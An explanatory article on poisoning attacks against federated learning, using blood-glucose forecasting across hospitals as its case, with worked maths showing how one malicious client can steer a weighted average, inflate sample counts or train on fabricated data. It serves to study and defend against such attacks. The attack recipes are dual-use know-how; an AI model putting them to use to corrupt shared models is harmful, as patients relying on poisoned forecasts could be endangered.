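# Malicious clients in federated medical forecasting: how poisoned updates damage averaged models, and how decentralised schemes compare

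## Federated learning and glucose forecasting: the background

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties without any party sharing its data. The parties, called clients, train copies of the model on their own records and exchange only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016 for mobile phones. Medical researchers have since applied it to problems where patient records cannot easily leave the hospital, such as forecasting blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes.

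In federated learning, only the client sees the data it trained on. This privacy is the method's main attraction, but it also allows a client to send parameters that damage the shared model, by accident or on purpose. *Multi-Continental Healthcare Modelling Using Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known glucose experiment. One hospital with fabricated patients raised the error of a plainly averaged model to about 111 mg/dL, while the error stayed under 10 mg/dL in a scheme where hospitals vote on each new model.

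### Why hospitals train together

Sun and colleagues cite research in which glucose models trained on many people usually outperform models trained on one person, especially when that person's data are scarce. A newly diagnosed patient who began wearing a glucose sensor last week has almost no history to learn from, and needs a model already trained on other people's data. Piao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Preserved Blood Glucose Level Cross-Prediction*, call this the "cold start" problem.

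The simplest remedy would be to pool everyone's records for training, but each hospital or company treats its data as its own property, and approval for access is slow and varies by country. Federated learning avoids this problem by sharing model parameters instead of records.

Federated learning protects privacy, but only partially. An update, meaning the parameters a client sends after training, can never contain more information than the data behind it and generally contains much less, according to *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), the paper that named the method. The paper also gives a case in which an update reveals exactly which words a phone's owner has typed. Reconstructing private data from updates is a separate attack from corrupting the model, and keeping data private makes corruption harder to prevent.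 *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traces the danger of corruption to the fact that clients cannot see one another's data or training.

### One round of federated averaging

The algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging or FedAvg, works in rounds. With hospitals as the clients, a round goes like this:

1. A central server sends the current shared model to every hospital.
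2. Each hospital trains that model further on its own patients, for a fixed number of passes through the data.
3. Each hospital sends the server its new parameters, together with the number of training samples it used.
4. The server averages the parameters, weighting each hospital by its share of the samples. The result is the shared model for the next round.

In symbols, with $K$ hospitals,

$$\theta^{r} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k^{r}$$

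where $\theta_k^{r}$ stands for the parameters that hospital $k$ sends in round $r$, $n_k$ for its number of training samples and $n$ for the total over all hospitals. The server applies the formula to every parameter separately. Suppose three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 samples return the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for some parameter. Its new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44.

McMahan and colleagues tested averaging on pairs of small neural networks, training each network to recognise handwritten digits from its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but it fitted the full training set clearly better than either network alone when they had started from the same ones. This is why every round of FedAvg starts from a common model. FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a baseline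 in which clients communicate after every training step.

The formula includes no check on the incoming parameters, and the server also accepts the sample counts without checking them. McMahan and colleagues knew that a deployed system would encounter clients that "send corrupted updates", but they listed this among the practical problems outside the scope of their work.

### The forecasting task

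A continuous glucose monitor is a wearable sensor that measures a patient's glucose level. In Sun and colleagues' forecasting task, it takes a reading in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) every five minutes, or 288 a day. The model receives the last 24 readings, which cover two hours, along with the carbohydrates the patient has eaten, the insulin injected and the time of day. It predicts the glucose level six steps (30 minutes) ahead.

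Piao and colleagues forecast over the same 30 minutes from glucose readings alone. They argue that patients log meals and injections unreliably, and their earlier work estimated that sensor readings and timestamps together contributed 93.9% of the forecast. The two projects' models had different inputs, which matters when comparing their error figures.

Both projects measure error in the usual ways. For $M$ forecasts, with $g_i$ the true value and $\hat{g}_i$ the predicted one, the root mean square error (RMSE) and the mean absolute relative difference (MARD) are

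$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(g_i-\hat{g}_i)^2} \qquad\qquad \text{MARD} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|\hat{g}_i-g_i|}{g_i}$$

RMSE is in mg/dL, and the squaring makes large misses count for more. MARD is the average miss as a percentage of the true value. Three invented readings show how they differ:

| True value (mg/dL) | Forecast (mg/dL) | Miss (mg/dL) | Miss squared | Miss relative to true value |
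|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72 | 12 | 144 | 20% |
| 120 | 114 | 6 | 36 | 5% |
| 200 | 220 | 20 | 400 | 10% |

The squared misses add up to 580, so the RMSE is √(580/3), or about 13.9 mg/dL. The relative misses add up to 35%, which gives a MARD of about 11.7%. The third reading contributes most to the RMSE and the first contributes most to the MARD.

The effect of such an error on a patient depends on where in the glucose range it occurs. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) gives 70 to 180 mg/dL as the target range for most people with diabetes. Glucose below 70 is low, with a more serious level below 54, and glucose above 180 is high, with a second level above 250. Most adults should spend more than 70% of their time in range and less than 4% below 70. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*,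 low glucose is the main limit on treatment because it carries an acute risk of illness and death and because drugs that treat high glucose can lower it too far.

In the invented example, the 12 mg/dL miss is the dangerous one because the patient is about to fall to 60 and the forecast of 72 gives no warning. The larger miss, a forecast of 220 for a true 200, only replaces one high reading with another. Neither RMSE nor MARD directly measures this difference, but RMSE can be compared with the width of the target range, which is 110 mg/dL. A model with an RMSE of 111 misses by about that width and is useless for treatment. With an RMSE near 10, typical misses matter mainly close to the thresholds, and a 0.5 mg/dL difference in RMSE between two such models probably matters very little.

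### Malicious and faulty clients

A malicious client sends harmful updates on purpose, or is controlled by an intruder who does, whereas a faulty client does harm by accident. For example, a hospital might export its glucose data in millimoles per litre, the unit common in Europe, to a federation that expects mg/dL. A reading of 180 mg/dL would then arrive as 10, and the hospital would unknowingly train its model on data in which every patient appears to have life-threateningly low glucose.

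Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, judge that non-malicious failures are generally less damaging than attacks but may well be more common. Whoever receives an update often cannot tell the two apart. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, note that for detection there is no difference between deliberate corruption meant to spoil the whole model and an arbitrary system failure. Researchers use the word "Byzantine", borrowed from distributed computing, for any participant that may send arbitrary values, whatever the motive.

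The survey *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) divides deliberate attacks into two types by what the attacker tampers with. In data poisoning, the client follows the prescribed training procedure but uses fabricated or altered data, which produces a harmful update. In model poisoning, the client alters the model parameters before sending them.

Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because an attacker who can edit updates can submit any update that bad data could produce, as well as some that it could not. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No training data will make the slope 50, but an attacker who edits the update can enter 50 or any other value. Model poisoning also requires more access, however. To poison the data on someone else's phone, an attacker only needs to influence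 what the phone records, but to edit its updates, he must break into the device. This difference matters much less when the attacker is a hospital, which runs its own software and can do either.

Attacks can also be untargeted, degrading the model for everybody, or targeted, changing its behaviour only on selected inputs. A targeted attack on a glucose model might, for instance, make it overlook only the approach of low values, which would barely change the average error. If a model has an RMSE of 10 mg/dL and an attacker triples its errors on the 4% of readings that are low, the overall RMSE rises to about 11.5, which could pass for ordinary variation between hospitals. Mild untargeted damage can also escape notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a service whose operators, without a reliable benchmark, cannot tell that their model's 80% accuracy could have been 85%.

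### Two forms of decentralisation

Several of the proposed remedies are called "decentralised", a word with more than one meaning in this field. McMahan and colleagues use "decentralized data" to mean only that the data stay where they are; a server still combines the updates. In the stricter sense, decentralised federated learning has no combining server and takes two forms, peer-to-peer and ledger-based.

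In peer-to-peer averaging, each client exchanges model parameters with its neighbours in a network and averages theirs with its own. Piao and colleagues do this with patients' devices arranged in a ring, in clusters or at random. Each device sends its parameters to its active neighbours, averages the parameters it receives with its own, trains on its own readings and repeats the process. During training, each client has its own model instead of sharing a single one, and the models become more similar as information travels through the network.

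Ledger-based federated learning keeps one shared model but replaces the server with a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party controls it. Programs stored on the blockchain, called smart contracts, can coordinate each training round. In Sun and colleagues' scheme, some of the hospitals compute the same weighted average as in FedAvg and vote on whether to accept it.

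Both forms still require some central decisions. Avent and colleagues observe that someone must choose the model and its settings, and find the error when training goes wrong.

Neither form determines who checks the updates, if anyone does. Screening, meaning any test or rule that rejects or limits suspicious updates, is a separate choice. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* describes a family of methods in which the server screens by removing or weakening updates that look very unlike the others. Peers can average without screening, as in the procedure of Piao and colleagues, where a device averages whatever its active neighbours send. A ledger could record an average whether or not the updates had been checked. So when a voting scheme on a blockchain beats plain FedAvg under attack, it has both added screening and removed the server, and the result alone cannot show that removing the server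 helped.

### Hospitals are not phones

Much of the research on poisoning is about phones, and its conclusions do not carry over directly to hospitals. According to Avent and colleagues, a federation of organisations typically has 2 to 100 clients, while a federation of devices can have up to ten billion. A phone will probably take part in only one round. Most organisations take part in every round, so a malicious one can attack repeatedly and adjust its attack as training proceeds. It also has a larger share of the average. One of six hospitals with equal amounts of data has a weight of one sixth, while one of a thousand equally weighted phones in a round has a weight of one thousandth. Avent and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a single client may be insignificant among phones but could have "enormous impact" among organisations.

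Shejwalkar and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the practical risk. They consider model poisoning unlikely because organisations sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. They tested data poisoning in simulated federations of fifty organisations and found it completely ineffective, even against plain averaging. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* likewise treats poisoning as a lesser worry among organisations, which are harder to compromise than devices.

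The disagreement is partly about how likely an attack is and partly about how much damage it would do. A contract may deter a hospital from cheating, but it doesn't reduce the hospital's weight in the average or prevent a faulty export in the wrong unit. The experimental finding is harder to dismiss, but it comes from classification tasks with fifty clients, where an equal share of the average is 2%. In the glucose federation that Sun and colleagues attacked, one of the six hospitals was malicious, and data poisoning alone was enough to ruin the averaged model.

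## Why one client can move an average

A client that edits its own update can set a plain average to any value. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves this for every rule that adds up the clients' contributions with fixed weights, and FedAvg is such a rule. A client that only fabricates its data usually has less control. The harm it does depends on how many clients there are, how large the fabricated values are and how long the clients train between averages.

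### The proof

Blanchard and colleagues consider $n$ workers that each send a vector to a server, in their case a proposed change to the model's parameters. The server combines the vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ with fixed weights, none of them zero:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i$$

Let $U$ be any vector at all. If worker $n$ is malicious and knows what the others are sending, it can send

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

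Multiplying this by $\lambda_n$ and adding the other workers' terms gives $F = U$, which completes the proof. The malicious worker has cancelled everyone else's contribution and set the result to its own choice, $U$. It can do this in every round and so prevent training from ever converging.

In FedAvg the weights are $\lambda_k = n_k/n$, and clients send their parameters instead of changes to them, but the algebra is the same. For example, six hospitals might have equal amounts of data and train a model with one parameter. Five honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which add up to 5. To make the average −3, the sixth sends 6 × (−3) − 5 = −23, and the server computes (5 − 23)/6 = −3.

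A real hospital would not normally see the other five updates, but it receives the shared model at the start of each round, and late in training the honest updates differ little from that model. Suppose it guesses that the other five values add up to 5.5 when they really add up to 5. It then sends −23.5, and the average comes out at −3.08, which is close enough to the target of −3 for most purposes. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model does not need to guess. Shejwalkar and colleagues attack plain averaging by multiplying a harmful update by an arbitrarily large constant, such as 10²⁰.

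Changing the weights doesn't help, because the proof holds for any nonzero weights. The server could set the malicious client's weight to zero, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, it would first have to identify that client. The proof doesn't cover rules that are not weighted sums, such as taking the median of each parameter.

The proof also does not depend on the server, which Blanchard and colleagues assume to be reliable. Hospitals that compute the same weighted sum for a blockchain are just as exposed, and so are devices in peer-to-peer averaging, although a malicious client there directly controls only its neighbours' models. Removing the server therefore cannot solve the problem by itself. Agreement on each update cannot solve it either because, as Blanchard and colleagues argue, the clients cannot check whether anyone computed the update correctly from real data.

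### Fabricated data in an average

In data poisoning, the client has to send parameters that training would produce from some set of data. A regression with a single slope shows how this limits the damage. Let the model forecast future glucose as $\theta$ times the current reading. Hospital $k$ fits the slope by least squares:

$$\theta_k = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

where $x_i$ is a current reading and $y_i$ the later one. Suppose the true slope is 1, and five honest hospitals find it. The sixth fills its records with random numbers between −10 and 10, drawn independently for $x$ and $y$. Because its numbers are unrelated, its slope is 0, apart from chance. With equal numbers of samples, FedAvg gives (5 × 1 + 0)/6 = 5/6, or 0.83. A patient with a reading of 180 mg/dL gets a forecast of 150.

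That forecast is bad, but a hospital that edited its parameters could have made it −540. The sixth hospital's model makes up one sixth of the average in both attacks, but training on random data gives that model a slope of only 0.

An attacker could do more damage by choosing the false data carefully than by using random data. In this simple model, records in which $y$ is always −23 times $x$ produce a slope of −23, and the average falls to −3, just as it did under model poisoning. Requiring every reading to lie between 40 and 400 mg/dL would prevent this, because no dataset could then produce a slope below 0.1 or above 10. But a hospital could still raise the average slope to 2.5 by fabricating patients who all go from 40 to 400, and the model would then forecast 300 for a patient at 120. Only the hospital can run the check, since the data never leave it, so the check helps against bad records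 from patients or suppliers but not against a malicious hospital.

The weight of one sixth also depends on an honest sample count. FedAvg weights each client by its share of the reported samples, and inventing patients takes almost no effort. If the sixth hospital invents ten times as many records as each of the others has, its weight rises to 10/15 and the averaged slope falls to 0.33. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, list equal weights as an alternative. Equal weights remove the incentive to invent patients, but they give a small clinic as much influence as a large hospital, and the clinic may be the malicious one. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the size of each client's dataset was a highly effective defence against data poisoning in their simulations of large federations.

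### Averaging compared with pooling

The same fabricated records would also enter a model trained on pooled data. Write $s_k$ for the mean of the squared readings $x_i^2$ at hospital $k$. The pooled slope is then

$$\theta_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_k n_k s_k \theta_k}{\sum_k n_k s_k}$$

In this model, FedAvg and pooled training both produce a weighted average of the hospitals' slopes. FedAvg weights each hospital by its number of samples, while pooling weights it by that number times the mean square of the sample values, so large values count for more.

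Random numbers between −10 and 10 have a mean square of 100/3, or about 33.3. If real glucose has a mean of 140 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 50, its mean square is 140² + 50² = 22,100. The fabricated readings are so small by comparison that the attack has practically no effect on the pooled slope, which is 5 × 22,100/(5 × 22,100 + 33.3), or 0.9997.

However, developers often standardise their data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives real values a mean square of 1. If the fabricated values enter the pool unstandardised, they are now the larger ones, and the pooled slope falls to 5/(5 + 33.3), or 0.13.

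| Scale of the data | Mean square, real | Mean square, fabricated | FedAvg slope | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data in mg/dL | 22,100 | 33.3 | 0.83 | 0.9997 |
| Real data standardised, fabricated data not | 1 | 33.3 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Each hospital standardises its own data | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

In the second case, a patient at 240 mg/dL is two standard deviations above the mean. The pooled model forecasts 153 for this patient and the averaged model 223, so pooling does much more harm, whereas averaging does more harm in the first case. With equal sample counts, the two methods give the same slope when real and fabricated values have the same mean square. If an experiment finds that averaging fails where pooling does not, the reader needs to know the scale of the fabricated data before attributing the failure to averaging.

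The amount of local training matters as well. The FedAvg column assumes that every hospital trains until its slope stops changing, but in practice hospitals stop after a fixed number of passes. At the opposite extreme, each hospital takes a single step of gradient descent per round. Averaging those steps is the same as taking one step on the pooled data, so after many rounds FedAvg arrives at the pooled slope. Anything in between gives an intermediate result. For the case in the second row, with a learning rate of 0.01:

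| Training steps per hospital in each round | FedAvg slope after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 |

The large fabricated values produce large gradients, so the sixth hospital's model reaches its slope of 0 within a few steps, while the honest hospitals' models have barely changed. Longer training lets the honest models catch up. The effect is reversed with real data in mg/dL, where longer local training makes the averaged model worse.

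### Networks with several layers

Averaging the parameters of linear models is the same as averaging their forecasts. This is not true of neural networks, because each layer's output is the next layer's input, so parameters from different layers are multiplied together. The smallest example has two layers with one parameter each, and its forecast is $a \times b \times x$. If five honest hospitals have $a = b = 1$ and the sixth, after training on random data, has $a = b = 0$, both averages are 5/6 and the slope of the combined model is 25/36, or 0.69. The slope would be 0.48 with four such layers and 0.16 with ten.

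A client's parameters can spoil the average even when its own forecasts are perfect. If the sixth hospital has $a = b = -1$, its slope is 1, the same as everyone else's, but the average of each parameter is 4/6 and the combined slope is 0.44. FedAvg's common starting model limits this problem among honest hospitals by keeping their parameters close together. A malicious hospital can still move its parameters a long way within one round by training on fabricated data with an unusual scale.

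Multiplying averaged parameters doesn't always increase the damage. A client with $a = b = 7$ has a slope of 49, but averaging the parameters gives a slope of only 4, compared with 9 from averaging the forecasts. The damage to a real network therefore cannot be calculated from the client's weight in the average alone. With the mean and spread assumed above, a slope of 0.83 would by itself cause an RMSE of about 25 mg/dL, far less than the 111 mg/dL that Sun and colleagues measured with one malicious hospital in six.

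### Repeated rounds

Harm that is small in any one round can accumulate. In the earlier one-slope model, with each hospital standardising its own data, suppose that local training takes a hospital a tenth of the way from the shared slope to its own. Training starts from a perfect shared slope of 1. In the first round the sixth hospital returns 0.9, and the average drops only to 0.983. After ten rounds the average is 0.89, and it eventually settles at 0.83. If the sixth hospital behaved honestly from the second round on, the shared slope would recover a tenth of its remaining distance to 1 each round.

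How often a malicious client takes part matters nearly as much as its weight, because the other clients can repair damage in rounds it misses. A malicious hospital that joins every round gives them no chance to do so. If the server picks a malicious phone only once in a long training run, later rounds may undo the harm if it was small, but an update multiplied by 10²⁰ may damage the model beyond repair.

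### What share can an attacker realistically hold?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that plain averaging survives in very large federations because attackers can't control enough of the clients. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks assumed that the attacker controlled 20 to 50% of clients. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. The paper puts a realistic share at no more than 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which is harder to carry out. For the keyboard, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of about $25 each, excluding engineers' pay.

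At those shares, their simulated attacks on plain averaging had these effects on accuracy:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in images (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Classifying shoppers (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper gives inconsistent results for a third task, handwriting recognition. In its introduction, accuracy falls by 2 points under data poisoning and 10 under model poisoning, but in its results section the falls are about 5 and 2 points respectively. The data-poisoning loss is small in both sections. The shopping task had a larger loss of 9 points, caused by one client in ten thousand.

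Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness to random selection, since the server picks only a few clients per round and most rounds include no malicious one. This explanation is incomplete for model poisoning, because they also state that a single selected model-poisoning client stops plain averaging from learning anything further. The handwriting simulation involved 25,000 selections, with 50 clients in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of clients were malicious, the server would pick a malicious client two or three times on average, and would have about a 92% chance of picking at least one.

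How damage is measured probably explains much of the gap. Shejwalkar and colleagues score each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that was good in round 300 and useless from round 301 on would count as good. To get the same benefit, an operator would have to keep old versions of the model and test them on trustworthy data, steps that plain averaging doesn't include.

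Neither tiny shares nor random selection protects hospitals. The next table applies the earlier examples to federations of different sizes where every client takes part in every round. The honest slope is 1 throughout.

| Clients | Weight of one client | Slope if one client trains on random data | The same with four layers | Value one client must send to make the average 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
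| 5 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.41 | −4 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.66 | −9 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.92 | −49 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | −9,999 |

Adding clients dilutes the effect of random data but doesn't protect against model poisoning, because the attacker can send a larger number to compensate. For a patient at 180 mg/dL, the one-layer model forecasts 176 with fifty clients and 144 with five. The 4 mg/dL error would be easy to miss among ordinary forecasting errors, while the 36 mg/dL error could hide dangerously high blood glucose.

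This fits the finding of Shejwalkar and colleagues that data poisoning had no effect among fifty organisations. The attackers in that test were individual users, such as a hospital's patients, who gave bad records to their organisation. They were either spread evenly across the organisations or concentrated in a few. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain the concentrated case by the very large number of honest organisations, which outweighed the few bad ones. Five honest hospitals cannot outweigh a sixth in the same way. The researchers did not test model poisoning among organisations, which they consider unlikely.

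Newer experiments test larger shares of malicious clients. In *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had every client take part in every round. Under model poisoning, plain averaging of digit-recognition models reached an average accuracy of 75.1% when the clients held similar data and 56.5% when their data differed. Without an attack, the averages over all the combining rules in the benchmark were 98.5% and 91.4%. Hospitals are closer to the case where data differ, since their patients, sensors and treatments vary. When Zhang and colleagues varied the malicious share, they started at 5 clients out of 50, which is equivalent to one hospital among ten, so their results have little bearing on one among fifty.

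The benchmark also shows that an attack can succeed with little loss in accuracy. In its targeted attacks, clients train on images with a hidden mark to make the model misclassify any image with that mark. With plain averaging, the model kept an average accuracy of 89.6% on the digits, but the attacks succeeded on 76.7% of the marked images. Several of these attacks also enlarged the update, so they were not pure data poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so their reassuring results don't cover a model that fails on selected patients.

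The study closest in size to a small hospital federation comes from network security. In *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices*, Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2021) used traffic from nine household and office devices, so they could have at most nine clients, each making up at least a ninth of the federation. The federated models did about as well as models trained on pooled data when there was no attack, but Rey and colleagues found plain averaging "highly vulnerable" to several kinds of attack by a single malicious client.

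## One hospital with fabricated patients: the glucose experiment

Sun and colleagues found that a single hospital with five invented patients made an averaged glucose model about ten times less accurate than a model that any of the five honest hospitals could have trained alone. Their own blockchain-based scheme, Multi-Continental Glucose Prediction (MCGP), lost almost no accuracy under the same attack. The experiment is good evidence that plain averaging is fragile among a handful of hospitals, but much weaker evidence that a blockchain is the remedy, because it did not include a server that screens its updates.

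### The simulated hospitals

The patients came from the UVA/Padova simulator, a glucose simulation program approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Sun and colleagues used a modified version that let them set meals and insulin doses, and generated 28 days of data for each of 30 adults with type 1 diabetes. They assigned five adults to each of five hospitals and kept the other five only for testing the models on new people.

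The experiment used one week of each patient's data for training, including 5% for validation, and the remaining three weeks for testing. At 288 readings a day per patient, each hospital had about 10,000 readings in its training week. In the attack, a sixth hospital joined with five fake patients, whose readings made up a sixth of all the training data.

The fake records were random numbers, ranging from −10 to 10 for glucose, −5 to 5 for insulin, −1 to 1 for time and −3 to 3 for an input the paper calls "measure", presumably the meals. Sun and colleagues had in mind a lazy hospital that might try to collect the tokens MCGP pays its participants by generating random data instead of gathering real records. This is a crude form of data poisoning, since the attacker doesn't disguise its data or change tactics if the attack fails.

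All 30 patients came from the same simulator, although the paper's abstract mentions datasets from Europe, North America and Asia. Only the computers were spread across those continents, with the team testing the full workflow on four PCs and a server in Toronto, Shanghai, Shandong, Newcastle and London. The team ran the experiments on a graphics card to save time. Two participants had networking trouble, one because China's national firewall restricted access to resources that MCGP needed.

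### Models and training

The experiment used two kinds of forecasting model. The first, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes the two hours of readings in order and carries a memory from each reading to the next. Tshabalala and Guo (2026) describe the standard version in *A Federated Learning Framework with Blockchain for Privacy-Preserving Continuous Glucose Monitoring*. At each step, it computes three "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. The second, NNPG, is a simpler neural network for glucose forecasting that has no such memory.

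Training lasted 40 rounds. In each round, a hospital made 5,000 passes through its own data, which Sun and colleagues considered enough for its model to converge. In MCGP, only half of the hospitals train in each round, while the other half vote on whether to accept the new average.

### Accuracy with and without the attacker

The tables below give average errors for two groups of patients. The "current" patients are five of the 25 in the hospitals' training data, one from each hospital. The "unseen" patients are the five who belonged to no hospital. For the LSTM, the results were:

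| Training method | RMSE, current (mg/dL) | RMSE, unseen (mg/dL) | MARD, current | MARD, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital alone (range of five) | 10.91–11.09 | 10.69–11.20 | 5.98–6.05% | 6.29–6.49% |
| Pooled training, no attacker | 9.56 | 9.42 | 5.40% | 5.64% |
| Pooled training, attacker | 11.15 | 11.68 | 6.23% | 6.65% |
| FedAvg, attacker | 111.26 | 107.35 | 78.16% | 78.88% |
| MCGP, no attacker | 9.35 | 9.27 | 5.23% | 5.44% |
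| MCGP, attacker | 9.62 | 9.67 | 5.35% | 5.62% |

For NNPG, the pattern was similar but the averaged model failed less badly:

| Training method | RMSE, current (mg/dL) | RMSE, unseen (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital alone (range of five) | 13.13–13.55 | 12.89–13.38 |
| Pooled training, no attacker | 10.97 | 10.69 |
| Pooled training, attacker | 22.48 | 24.31 |
| FedAvg, attacker | 54.83 | 53.35 |
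| MCGP, no attacker | 10.27 | 10.16 |
| MCGP, attacker | 10.17 | 10.09 |

On current patients, NNPG's MARD under attack was 27.7% with FedAvg and 12.0% with pooled training, compared with about 7% for a hospital alone.

Training together helped only modestly when every hospital was honest. MCGP's LSTM had an RMSE about 1.6 mg/dL below that of a typical hospital working alone, while the attack on FedAvg added about 100 mg/dL. If plain averaging without an attacker is as accurate as MCGP, and a hospital has to use whatever model it receives, joining the federation lowers its expected error only when the chance of an attack is below about 1.6%. A real hospital could test the shared model against its own and keep the better one. It would then miss the improvement and waste some computing if an attack occurred.

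Pooled training withstood the attack much better than averaging did, although the fake records entered the pool without any check. The LSTM's error rose by 1.6 mg/dL, which roughly cancelled the benefit of pooling, and NNPG's error doubled. A pooled network trains on real and fake records together, so it can learn to treat them separately if the fake values look nothing like the real ones. The LSTM was probably flexible enough to do this, while the simpler NNPG was not. In FedAvg, the sixth hospital trains for 5,000 passes on only random numbers, and the server averages the result into everyone's model.

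The pooled result is also evidence that central control did not cause the collapse. Pooled training is more centralised than FedAvg and also had no screening, yet its LSTM had an RMSE of only 11 mg/dL.

### Forecasts at a fifth of the true value

A MARD of 78% could mean that the forecasts were near 22% of the true values or near 178%. The lower figure is more likely because the sixth hospital's fake glucose values average zero, so training on them pulls forecasts towards zero.

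The per-patient results suggest that the averaged LSTM shrank all its forecasts by a similar proportion. Across the ten test patients, RMSE varied from 92 to 133 mg/dL, but MARD stayed between 77% and 82%. The two averages are also consistent, because a 78% error on every forecast and an RMSE of 111 mg/dL imply a typical glucose level of about 142 mg/dL, which is plausible for people with diabetes.

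This is a far larger reduction than in the one-slope example, where a hospital with one sixth of the weight reduced forecasts to five sixths of the true value. Sun and colleagues do not explain the difference. A likely cause is that an LSTM applies the same parameters at each of the 24 readings, so a small distortion can compound.

At 22% of the true value, the forecasts would look like this:

| True glucose in 30 minutes (mg/dL) | Forecast (mg/dL) |
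|---|---|
| 60 (low) | 13 |
| 120 (in range) | 26 |
| 180 (top of the range) | 40 |
| 250 (very high) | 55 |
| 320 (very high) | 70 |

The model would forecast low glucose for almost everyone almost all the time. Patients who trusted these forecasts would eat sugar or hold back insulin when their glucose was normal or high. In type 1 diabetes, going without insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

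NNPG seems to have failed differently. If it had shrunk every forecast by 28%, its RMSE would have been about 40 mg/dL instead of 55, so its misses must have been concentrated at high glucose. A forecast stuck near 115 mg/dL would fit. For glucose with a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 50, always forecasting 115 gives an RMSE of 56 and, if the values have their usual skew towards the high end, a MARD of about 27%. This pattern is inferred from only two averages, and other patterns could also produce them. A model stuck at 115 would be dangerous in a less obvious way, because 115 is a healthy value and the patient would never receive a warning.

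### Noticing the failure

The LSTM's failure would be easy to notice. For any true value below about 180 mg/dL, the forecast would be below 40, the lowest reading Tshabalala and Guo give for a current glucose sensor. A hospital that tested the shared model on its own patients would find an error of about 111, compared with 11 for its own model. It would presumably stop using the shared model before any patient saw a forecast.

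Safeguards can also be built into the device: *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijavanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an insulin-delivery system that protects patients from malicious forecasting models, partly by involving the patients in the defence. The team tested it with seven people in everyday use and in simulations, and reports that it kept patients safe even under attack.

Smaller errors are harder to catch. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that lets malicious clients choose the damage in advance, for example a 10% loss of accuracy, and approach it at an inconspicuous rate. A 10% increase in MCGP's clean LSTM error would bring it to 10.3 mg/dL, still lower than any hospital achieved alone. A hospital that compared the shared model with its own would therefore keep the poisoned one.

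An attack can also have no effect on average error. *TimeGuard* (2026) proposes a defence for forecasting models against backdoor attacks, which work like the hidden marks in the image benchmark. A glucose model with a backdoor could have an RMSE of 9 on every test patient and still fail whenever a chosen pattern appeared in the readings. Sun and colleagues' fake hospital tests neither kind of attack. Its result shows how much harm plain averaging permits, but an attacker who wanted to hurt patients would probably aim for a smaller error.

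### The missing comparisons

In their text, Sun and colleagues compare FedAvg's RMSE of 111.263 with 9.354 for MCGP, but MCGP's figure comes from the run without the attacker and should be 9.623. They make the same mistake with MARD, giving 5.232% for MCGP instead of 5.354%. Neither correction matters much, because FedAvg's RMSE is still more than 100 mg/dL higher.

The smaller differences in the tables are harder to interpret because the paper gives no error bars. MCGP's NNPG model was 0.1 mg/dL more accurate with the attacker than without. Training on random records is unlikely to have improved it, so the results probably vary by at least that much from run to run. The LSTM's 0.27 mg/dL drop in accuracy under attack could be partly or entirely the same kind of variation. The averages also hide some differences between patients. For one unseen patient, the LSTM's error rose from 12.6 to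 13.6 mg/dL under attack.

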